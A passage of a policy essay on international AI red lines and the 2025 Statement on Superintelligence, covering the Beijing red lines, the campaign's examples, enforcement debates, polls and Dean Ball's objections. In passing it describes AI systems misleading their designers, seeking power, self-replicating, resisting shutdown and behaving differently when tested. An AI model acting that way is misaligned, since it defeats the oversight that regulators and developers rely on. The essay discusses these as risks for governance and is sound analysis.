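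The call also contains no red lines. The campaign gives examples in its FAQ but says it does not endorse any in particular, because scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together.

### The Beijing red lines

One precedent for the campaign was a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), those attending included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

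- have the power to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and take part
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence"
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things

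The ban on deception protects the other four, since a safety test is useless if the system can fake the result. The ban on seeking power is probably the hardest to apply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the post on the OECD's site, raises the question of whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless job would count. It suggests covering any action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. That definition is more precise, but it might also prohibit an assistant from installing a useful program.

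To enforce the red lines, the scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that its rules fell short of global standards.

All five Beijing red lines concern the behaviour of AI systems and reflect the worries of the catastrophic-risk camp. They would not prevent a government from putting facial recognition on every street corner. The 2025 campaign added limits on what people may do with AI, and these limits account for most of its overlap with the present-harm camp.

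### The campaign's examples

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now gives ten examples, six about uses and four about behaviours.

| Type | Example | What the rule would forbid | Earlier agreement cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | US and Chinese leaders, 2024 |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
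| Use | Mass surveillance | AI for mass surveillance and social scoring | UNESCO recommendation of 2021, adopted by 193 states |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human | None |
| Use | Child safety | AI-made child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | None |
| Use | Mass persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
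| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help people to develop them | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | IDAIS Beijing statement, 2024 |
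| Behaviour | Shutdown | Systems that people cannot switch off at once after losing control of them | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

The campaign added the entries on children and mass persuasion after the launch. The child-safety entry calls for assessments of children's rights before release and monitoring afterwards. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that participants in a workshop had recommended both.

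The agreements in the last column differ a lot in strength. The weapons conventions bind the states that joined them, though they were not written with chatbots in mind. UNESCO's recommendation has the support of the most governments but is not binding, so a state can adopt it and continue surveilling its citizens. Scientists wrote the Beijing statement, and experts and civil society groups support the Universal Guidelines, so neither binds any government. The campaign cites no agreement for half of its examples.

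The categories of uses and behaviours also overlap. The cyberattack example appears under behaviours, but it forbids people from releasing a dangerous agent. Surveillance can go under either heading. In the OECD post's example, a user asks an AI agent to keep their home safe. If surveillance is a forbidden behaviour, the agent must refuse to track the neighbours, even though the user's aim is legitimate.

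### Defining impersonation

Six months before the call's launch, Russell and eight colleagues proposed three tests for a good red line in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply everywhere. Impersonation is a useful test case because almost everyone understands the objection to it, but the details are still difficult to work out.

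"Impersonation" can mean a fraudster using AI to copy the voice of somebody's daughter, or a chatbot letting its user believe that it is a person. The OECD post treats the first as a forbidden use and the second as a forbidden behaviour. The campaign's example concerns systems that deceive "users", but in the voice-cloning case the user is the fraudster, not the parent who answers the phone. A workable rule would have to say whether it protects everyone who hears or reads what a system produces.

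The OECD post recommends starting from what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. A chatbot that admits to being AI when asked is acceptable, while a companion app that tells a lonely man it is a woman living in Leeds is not. In between, a user might ask a chatbot to play a detective in a story and then ask the detective whether he is human, or a customer-service bot might call itself Emma to users who never ask whether it is AI.

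The rule has to specify when a system must identify itself, whether a user can waive this for a game, and how often the system may fail. Suppose testers ask a chatbot 10,000 times whether it is human and it wrongly says yes once. If the public asks the same question a million times a day, the chatbot will falsely claim to be human about 100 times a day. A red line has no exceptions, so strictly speaking this system has crossed it, but a regulator who insisted on zero failures might have to ban every chatbot on the market. The OECD post argues that error rates are not enough, because people deliberately search for prompts that make a system fail.

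One alternative would be to regulate the product instead of the model by requiring a permanent on-screen label, which an inspector could check in a minute. A label would help most users, but it wouldn't force developers to improve their safety engineering. Russell and his colleagues wanted red lines to do that by being hard to comply with, requiring much more than simple filters on a system's output.

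### Defining self-replication

The OECD post expects self-replication to be easier to define, since someone can observe files being copied to another computer. That seems right for the copying itself, but the terms around it are harder to define.

The campaign would ban systems that are *capable* of copying themselves without authorisation, so inspectors would have to test for the ability before anything went wrong. A December 2024 paper stated in its title that AI systems had passed the self-replicating red line. In the discussion of the launch post for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an organiser replied that the paper showed replication was possible in principle, but that the systems of the time could not do it at full scale on the internet. Developers had crossed the line before the campaign began if the test requires only one successful copy in a prepared environment, but not if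 the copies must survive on the open internet while people try to delete them.

Authorisation is ambiguous too. An engineer might tell an agent to use whatever resources it needs, and the agent might start ten copies of itself to share the work. The campaign's rule would arguably allow this, because a human gave permission in advance. The Beijing version also requires human assistance, so it would probably forbid the copying.

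Another reader objected that the ban might cover evolutionary algorithms, an old and harmless technique in which small programs copy and vary themselves inside a larger one. Someone correctly replied that such copying is contained, but the rule would then need to define containment. *Smokey, this is not Nam*, a later essay about AI agents, complains that these debates keep turning into arguments about what counts, while nobody asks what should change now.

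Self-improvement, which the same rule covers, is much harder. Participants in the campaign's London workshop pointed out that developers already use AI systems to improve other AI systems, so any limit will look arbitrary. CeSIA's plan for further research, *AI Red Lines*, suggested starting from thresholds that two companies had written into their own safety policies:

- One of OpenAI's indicators was a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, kept up for several months.
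- Anthropic's threshold was two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that effective training compute, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of that is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

These thresholds are at least numerical, but OpenAI's is five times the pace of 2024 and Anthropic's is twice the average pace of an earlier period, so someone would have to choose between them. Both are also based on how fast AI is improving, whereas the campaign's rule depends on whether a human authorised the improvement. A company could authorise every step and still exceed both thresholds.

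### Enforcement and the objections to it

The campaign proposes enforcement at three levels. A treaty would stop companies from moving to whichever country had the weakest rules. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write the audit procedures and check systems from any company or country.

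The organisers want binding rules because they don't trust voluntary promises. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, companies pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but nothing prevents a company from setting its threshold too high or not setting one. Careful companies then lose ground to less careful competitors.

#### Vague thresholds

Some early critics said that a call for red lines that didn't specify any was hardly different from a call for good regulation. The criticism has some force, because signers who agree that red lines are necessary may disagree about every example listed, and the list does not commit them to any. Even a ban that sounds precise can be hard to write. Russell and his colleagues noted that whether advice helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on what that person already knows.

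The campaign mainly answers that precise wording has to come from negotiation. CeSIA's research plan also cites civil aviation, where regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one in a billion flight hours. No natural threshold exists at that rate, but regulators chose it and the industry has to meet it. The comparison is partly fair, but engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, while CeSIA itself calls the current modelling of AI risk "bad".

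CeSIA also admits that a badly chosen red line could do more harm than good. In 2019 OpenAI was afraid to publish GPT-2, a weak system by later standards. CeSIA thinks this caution was reasonable at the time, but that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. It therefore wants laws that let experts update the technical definitions as the science changes. This would help keep thresholds from becoming obsolete, but governments may hesitate to sign a ban whose definitions can be changed later.

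#### Verification

The campaign's FAQ cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate. A reader of the launch post replied that the convention was closer to a warning. It had no verification measures, and the Soviet Union signed it and then massively expanded its secret weapons programme. An organiser who knew this history answered that it was why the call mentions enforcement and verification.

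The FAQ still cites the biological convention without a caveat, but it now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is a much better precedent than the biological convention for the kind of body the campaign wants. It is still limited, because inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch its destruction, but anyone who has a model's files can copy them.

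Researchers are working on ways to verify limits on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, covers secure enclosures for AI hardware and ways for rival parties to check each other's hardware and code. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Participants in the London workshop favoured a tamper-proof record of what a developer said about a system before release, so that the developer couldn't change its claims later.

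They were less confident about checking behaviour. A model may act differently when it detects a test. With weapons systems, an inspector may be unable to tell whether an officer thought about a decision or simply approved the machine's recommendation.

#### Unwilling major powers

The United States and China matter most to an agreement, since companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. The London participants thought that any universal rule on loss of control required coordination between the two countries, and that this coordination was hard to achieve. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security.

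The campaign answers that smaller countries can go first. Coalitions of middle powers and campaigners produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 without the largest military powers. Such treaties are therefore possible, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. An AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

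The campaign's better argument is that the United States and China have already agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails on AI when they met in 2026. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Other signs were less encouraging. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart. At the end of September, after a meeting at the White House, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026), the approach the campaign wants to replace.

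Participants in the London workshop had anticipated this. They broadly agreed that governments should start with smaller steps instead of waiting for an ambitious treaty, for example by writing red lines into public purchasing, financing and the rules for particular industries.

### Six domains from six workshops

In the six months or so after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries: in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi, and two in Paris. They report that the same six domains of risk "surfaced independently" at every one:

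- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" is probably too strong. The same campaign organised the events, and its examples were already public.

Mass surveillance and impersonation, both on the campaign's own list of examples, are missing. Impersonation is still partly covered, because a chatbot that poses as a child's friend would fall under children's safety or manipulation, but surveillance is not. Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks are standard subjects for the catastrophic-risk camp, and people in both camps worry about autonomous weapons and manipulation. Only children's safety is plainly about harm that is already widespread. Discrimination and the exploitation of workers are also missing.

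Yet some workshop participants did raise the present-harm camp's concerns. The 76 experts from 16 countries who met in London also discussed critical infrastructure and "human rights & justice". Under human rights, they considered banning the use of AI to decide criminal sentences or to monitor people for their political beliefs, and they wanted anyone affected by an AI decision to be able to challenge it. The Future Society's report on the workshop includes all of this, but the campaign's summary, which lists only the domains that came up everywhere, leaves it out.

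Seeking red lines that everyone accepts is a sensible way to prepare a treaty, but it puts the present-harm camp at a disadvantage. Governments have little reason to defend terrorists' access to biological weapons, whereas many of them run surveillance systems and would be giving up a power of their own. The London participants said that rules based on human rights have limited reach in a world with many non-democratic states. Russell and his colleagues had similarly listed discrimination as a possible red line but warned that countries disagree about which groups the law should protect, so it fails the test of applying everywhere.

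A campaign that asks for bans on "universally unacceptable" risks will tend to focus on dangers that threaten governments as well as citizens, so the tilt need not come from hostility to the present-harm camp. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which links national parliaments and cites the campaign, also leaves surveillance out of its four main concerns, which are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

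Some rights groups still find the idea useful. Global Partners Digital (2026) wants governments to treat red lines as part of their existing human rights obligations. Surveillance and discrimination would then be much harder to leave out, because the red lines would depend more on what human rights law already requires and less on what states are willing to accept.

### The deadline

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the signers asked for and are very unlikely to do so in time.

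The campaign's plan fell short of its demand from the start. The signers wanted red lines in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The plan in its FAQ was to secure either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them, so even complete success would have left the negotiations still to begin.

As a first step, the campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February. In its account of progress since the launch, the campaign mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by states.

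The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance then opened in Geneva on 6 July. The campaign wanted it to end with a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. More than 4,000 people took part. When a reporter asked what concrete result to expect, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said the co-chairs would write a summary. Member states would settle "common understandings on AI governance" at the next dialogue, in New York in 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026).

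Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters in Geneva that countries didn't have to wait for all 193 members. Her example was India's response to Grok, an AI app that people were using to undress women and girls in photographs. She said that India had made clear the app could not operate there with that feature, and that the feature was soon gone. This resembles the Beijing scientists' idea of using access to markets, though India acted alone and the harm was already happening.

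The General Assembly met again in September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 22 September, a year after Ressa's announcement, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This is the closest thing so far to the campaign's alliance of willing states. Regulators would need tests and probably an oversight body to enforce red lines, but mandatory testing alone doesn't prohibit anything.

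Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, and there is still no treaty.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. States could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

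On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and repeated a call to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Both issues are among the campaign's examples of red lines. The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December is the only date left on the list of opportunities that the London participants drew up.

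## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a month after Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines. That call left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but the institute chose one itself. The statement's signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

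The preamble begins with praise for AI tools, which "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". It then notes that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and lists the concerns this raises: human economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security, and possibly extinction. Extinction, the only AI danger named in the one-sentence statement of 2023, is the last of several here. All of these are dangers of superintelligence, though, so the ban would not help someone whom existing software has wrongly refused a loan.

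The ban would also not affect existing AI products or pause the next ordinary model. Zvi, who signed the statement, pointed out in the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own reckoning a reasonable version of the ban would have stopped almost nothing in that time.

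### What it would take to lift the ban

The Future of Life Institute did not specify which scientists would have to agree, how many of them, or who would announce their agreement. Its president, Max Tegmark, gave a fuller answer that November in a debate that Shapira hosted and transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark wanted independent experts with no money at stake to judge each system, as regulators do with medicines. The company would have to bring them a quantitative case, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

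A panel like this could reach a decision, but its approval would not be a broad scientific consensus. A consensus also looks distant if Tegmark's own numbers are roughly right. He and three MIT students studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which humans supervise a somewhat more capable AI, which supervises a still more capable one, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, the plan failed 92% of the time. Zvi doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

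Public buy-in is even vaguer. It could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good result in an opinion poll, and the institute did not specify which public it meant. The condition gives ordinary people a veto, even over a system that scientists consider safe. They could refuse because of jobs, religion or distrust of the company. Much of the present-harm camp wants the people affected by AI to have a say in it, so this is probably the part of the demand closest to what that camp wants.

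One reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to television, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Medicines must meet something like the first condition, scientific consensus on safety, before they can be sold. The second, strong public buy-in, is much more unusual. Regulators approve new antibiotics without polling the public.

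### Political breadth and breadth across the camps

The Future of Life Institute sought and got signers who had little in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. According to Hardin, the faith leaders included two prominent American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The leading scientists to sign were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter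 65* that this was the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

Bannon and Rice disagree about nearly everything in American politics, but a Republican and a Democrat can both fear losing control of AI. Recruiting from both parties does not bring in the AI camp that thinks this fear distracts from discrimination and surveillance. None of the signers Hardin singles out is known mainly for research on bias or discrimination in AI. Benanti, a theologian who writes about the ethics of technology, is perhaps the closest.

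Some signers did talk about more familiar harms. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, wrote that AI might advance human rights and reduce inequality, but that superintelligence might undermine such progress. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked much more bluntly whether AI really needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising, and said that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. The preamble defines the term differently, but his comment shows how a person could sign because of the chatbots already on the market.

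Tegmark had spoken to many of the first signers and found that their reasons varied. Mullen saw a loss of control as a threat to national security, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the government. Bannon worried that American workers would end up living on handouts. The faith leaders thought superintelligence would damage human dignity, and some objected to atheists building a new god.

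### The poll

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, weighted the sample to match the population, and gave a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", systems that work on their own about as well as skilled professionals, and rated reasons for and against developing it. They then did the same for "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Their views on whether companies should build the two came out like this:

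| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% figure is the sum of the first two rows for superhuman AI. Almost half of those people wanted it never to exist, a stricter position than the statement's, which allows the ban to be lifted. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), makes this clear, but the press release merged the two groups into one that wanted to wait for scientific agreement.

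The other famous figure, 5%, is the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The press release described this group as the only supporters of the status quo, and Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because his 95% includes people who were unsure and roughly 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which many people would also call the status quo. On that reading, 16% supported the status quo, though they were still outnumbered four to one.

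#### How the questions may have influenced the answers

Bryson Gillette made some effort to be balanced. The description of superhuman AI mentions both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and respondents rated both. But most people had probably never thought about the subject in this detail. The description included many researchers' expectation that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI would take perhaps months or even weeks, and it mentioned systems that could "outmaneuver human organizations". The risks respondents rated included human extinction and AI that becomes impossible to control. Someone who has just considered these is likely to be more cautious than someone polled without any introduction to the subject.

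The popular option also sounds as if it has no downside. Few people will say that a company should build something before anyone knows it is safe, unless waiting means giving something up. Rating benefits such as ending disease and competing with other countries did remind respondents what they might lose by waiting, but nobody had to choose between an earlier cure and a safer machine.

Respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. In a separate set of questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Respondents who worked in AI supported heavy regulation more than any other approach, but 52% of them also supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

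The poll found more opposition to superhuman AI among people who knew more about current systems. Of those who scored high on its knowledge test, 72% wanted to wait or never build superhuman AI, against 49% of those who scored low. This suggests that ignorance does not explain the opposition. But the test included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects whether someone has followed AI safety news.

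Later polls suggest that support for a ban depends on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) presented 1,004 likely voters with pairs of opposing statements in February 2026, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. The two results are compatible, because respondents may see a conditional ban as either a safety measure or a ban, depending on the other options.

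### Dean Ball's objection

The most discussed criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He thought the demand was easy to sign only because nobody had described what carrying it out would involve. He argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, so someone has to build at least large parts of one and test them in a closed setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do this. That group, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considered dangerous in itself. He also doubted that enough countries would cooperate. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

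Ball told Zvi's circle of commentators that he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. He objected to the clause about waiting until AI is proven safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had signed the right-to-warn letter. He had assumed that the drafters meant the clause as a compromise for people like Ball.

#### The replies

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values. As Zvi summarises the exchange, Alexander argued that people first need to find out how many others share a concern, and can work out a plan afterwards. He also asked why the version Ball had imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted the movement to abolish slavery as a reasonable comparison.

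Tegmark made a similar point with child labour, saying that campaigners called for a ban before anyone had settled who counted as a child or what counted as labour. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. This seems right, since an inspector can walk into a factory and see a nine-year-old working at a loom.

Another commentator, Simeon, disputed that a ban would lead to a monopoly, pointing out that societies routinely forbid unsafe technologies without handing them to one central power. Tegmark's comparison with biology supports this objection. Scientists need special facilities and prior approval to work on dangerous viruses, but many laboratories have both. If AI research followed that model, several competing groups could study parts of a superintelligence under supervision. This weakens Ball's argument about monopoly, though under an international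 ban somebody would still have to decide which groups qualify in every country.

By the November debate, Tegmark was defending something closer to a licensing system. He thought a law need not mention superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society refuses to accept, such as a model teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and leave each company to show that its system would not cause them. Russell had described the statement similarly at the launch, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

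Ball noticed the change and remarked that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the actual statement. He had a point, because Tegmark's "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that approves medicines, covers the statement's first condition but not its second. Regulators of medicines consult experts but do not wait for public enthusiasm.

#### Whose concerns the regulator would serve

Ball also opposed the licensing system. He would not support a law requiring nine judges to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but it would not worry him, because he expected them to approve nearly everything. He was more concerned that a board of unions and other interested parties, with a wider brief, might block a useful model because it would eliminate jobs. He predicted that many signers had much vaguer concerns than Tegmark's and would want this kind of board.

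Tegmark agreed that the signers' motives differed. He said he would be very happy to begin with a light requirement that, before launching a system, companies make a good quantitative case that it won't overthrow the US government. This would satisfy Mullen, but it would not help the workers Bannon had in mind, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still take their jobs.

This dispute rests on very different estimates of the risk. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. A powerful new regulator is easily the bigger danger if Ball is right, but almost any regulator is worth having if Tegmark is. Both men feared that ordinary people would lose their independence. Ball thought licensing would make this more likely by helping a small group that controlled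 AI rule over everyone else. Tegmark expected it from superintelligence itself, which he said would leave people living on handouts from the government or a technology executive.

Ball proposed instead to regulate mostly after the fact. Courts would hold companies liable for damage, and engineers would gradually turn experience into standards. For biological weapons, he preferred controls at physical bottlenecks, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. But he conceded that liability works badly for the worst disasters, because the damage could far exceed what the company owns. Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes had been fine for cars but would be a terrible way to handle hydrogen bombs.

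### An undefined term

Ball's other complaint was that nobody agrees what superintelligence is. He described a future model that has solved most outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research, and writes code and reasons about law better than any human. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not consider it inherently dangerous. A ban could easily cover it, along with a great deal of useful science.

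The preamble's definition might exclude this model if it were poor at, say, long-term planning or persuasion. But a regulator would then have to test the model on a great many tasks and decide how many count as the "essentially all" that the definition requires. In a paper Tegmark had co-written with Dan Hendrycks and others, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57% on a proposed measure of progress towards general AI. Those scores show how close a system is to human level, so a regulator could not use them to judge when one had gone well beyond it.

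Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also confused the terms. It gave AGI (artificial general intelligence) as another name for superintelligence, although AGI usually means AI at roughly human level. The article noted that some experts doubt that the technology will ever become that sophisticated.

People with such doubts may object to the word "superintelligence" because companies use it to attract money, and a statement against superintelligence repeats their promise that they can build it. In the debate, Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg had talked about superintelligence almost as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. Ball replied that Sam Altman might also be stretching the word when he predicted superintelligence within about three years, and that Tegmark could not dismiss one executive's talk as hype while relying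 on another's as a warning.

The preamble says only that companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence, which is true whether or not they can. The press release goes further, saying that leading experts believe such systems are less than ten years away. A sceptic could reason that banning something impossible does no harm, though someone in the present-harm camp may still think it takes attention away from present harms. Critics had made the same complaint about the "imagined" digital minds of the pause letter.

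### The missing chief executives

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023 but did not sign the Statement on Superintelligence. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and that all of them had chosen not to.

Tegmark explained these refusals by a split among people who worry about AI safety. Some think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. Others think nobody should be racing to build it. Both groups could sign the one-sentence 2023 statement, which required nothing of the companies, but he said the new one "conveniently separates" them. His explanation fits the text of the new statement, which would forbid what several companies had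 announced as their goal. But it is his account of people who had turned him down, and they may have had other reasons, including some of Ball's.

Several people who care about AI safety disliked being sorted this way. One reader wrote that it made sense to push for global coordination while preparing for a world in which it fails, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. This position fits neither of Tegmark's sides. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to his post, called the division counterproductive. So while the statement attracted people from outside the field whom no earlier AI letter had reached, it lost some of the catastrophic-risk camp.

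Rank seems to have affected who signed. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign. Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that they would have signed too but feared it would hurt their career. In response, he invited employees to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did, so that nobody would have to go first.

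### Signatures up to 2026

Gizmodo counted a little over 1,300 signatures at the launch. The list passed 15,000 the same day and reached almost 65,000 in its first ten days, by the end of October. That was nearly half of the 134,015 signatures the Future of Life Institute showed by mid-2026. At one stage the total included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute, which had been embarrassed by forgeries in 2023, now checks each email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It marks signers as "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature publicly.

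### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's next big text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), contains 33 principles, only one of which is the ban on superintelligence. According to Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) and the date on the declaration, representatives of churches, unions, campaign groups and others wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans in January to ratify it. They published it on 4 March.

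The preamble describes a choice between a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs, and a future of controllable tools. The principles come under five headings:

- Keeping humans in charge includes the ban, an off-switch for powerful systems, and a rule against designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown.
- Avoiding concentration of power rules out AI monopolies and government bailouts, and requires democratic support for major changes to work and society.
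- Protecting the human experience covers children, addictive design, labels on AI-made content, and testing chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.
- Human agency and liberty gives people rights over their personal data, including data that companies have used for training, and denies AI systems legal personhood.
- Responsibility and accountability makes developers liable for defects and threatens executives with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

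The newer declaration slightly changes the condition for lifting the ban. It requires a consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, whereas the 2025 statement requires a consensus that it *will* be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. That doubt would keep the ban in place under the 2025 statement, but not under the declaration.

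Many of the other principles concern things that AI already does. Several are devoted to liability, which the AI Now Institute had found missing from licensing proposals in 2023. But the declaration does not mention discrimination, racial bias, surveillance or the workers who label training data. It has much more about family and faith. This choice probably reflects who took part, since conservative and progressive groups could agree on protecting children much more easily than on racial justice.

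Even so, the list of signers includes more people from around the present-harm camp than the launch publicity did. Among them are Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the private messaging app Signal and co-founded the AI Now Institute; Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a long-standing privacy campaigner; and the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. The organisations include Public Citizen, Common Cause, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the union federation that had joined the TUC's letter to Rishi Sunak. PauseAI, ControlAI and the French Center for AI Safety are on the same list, as are Bannon, Rice, Bengio and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

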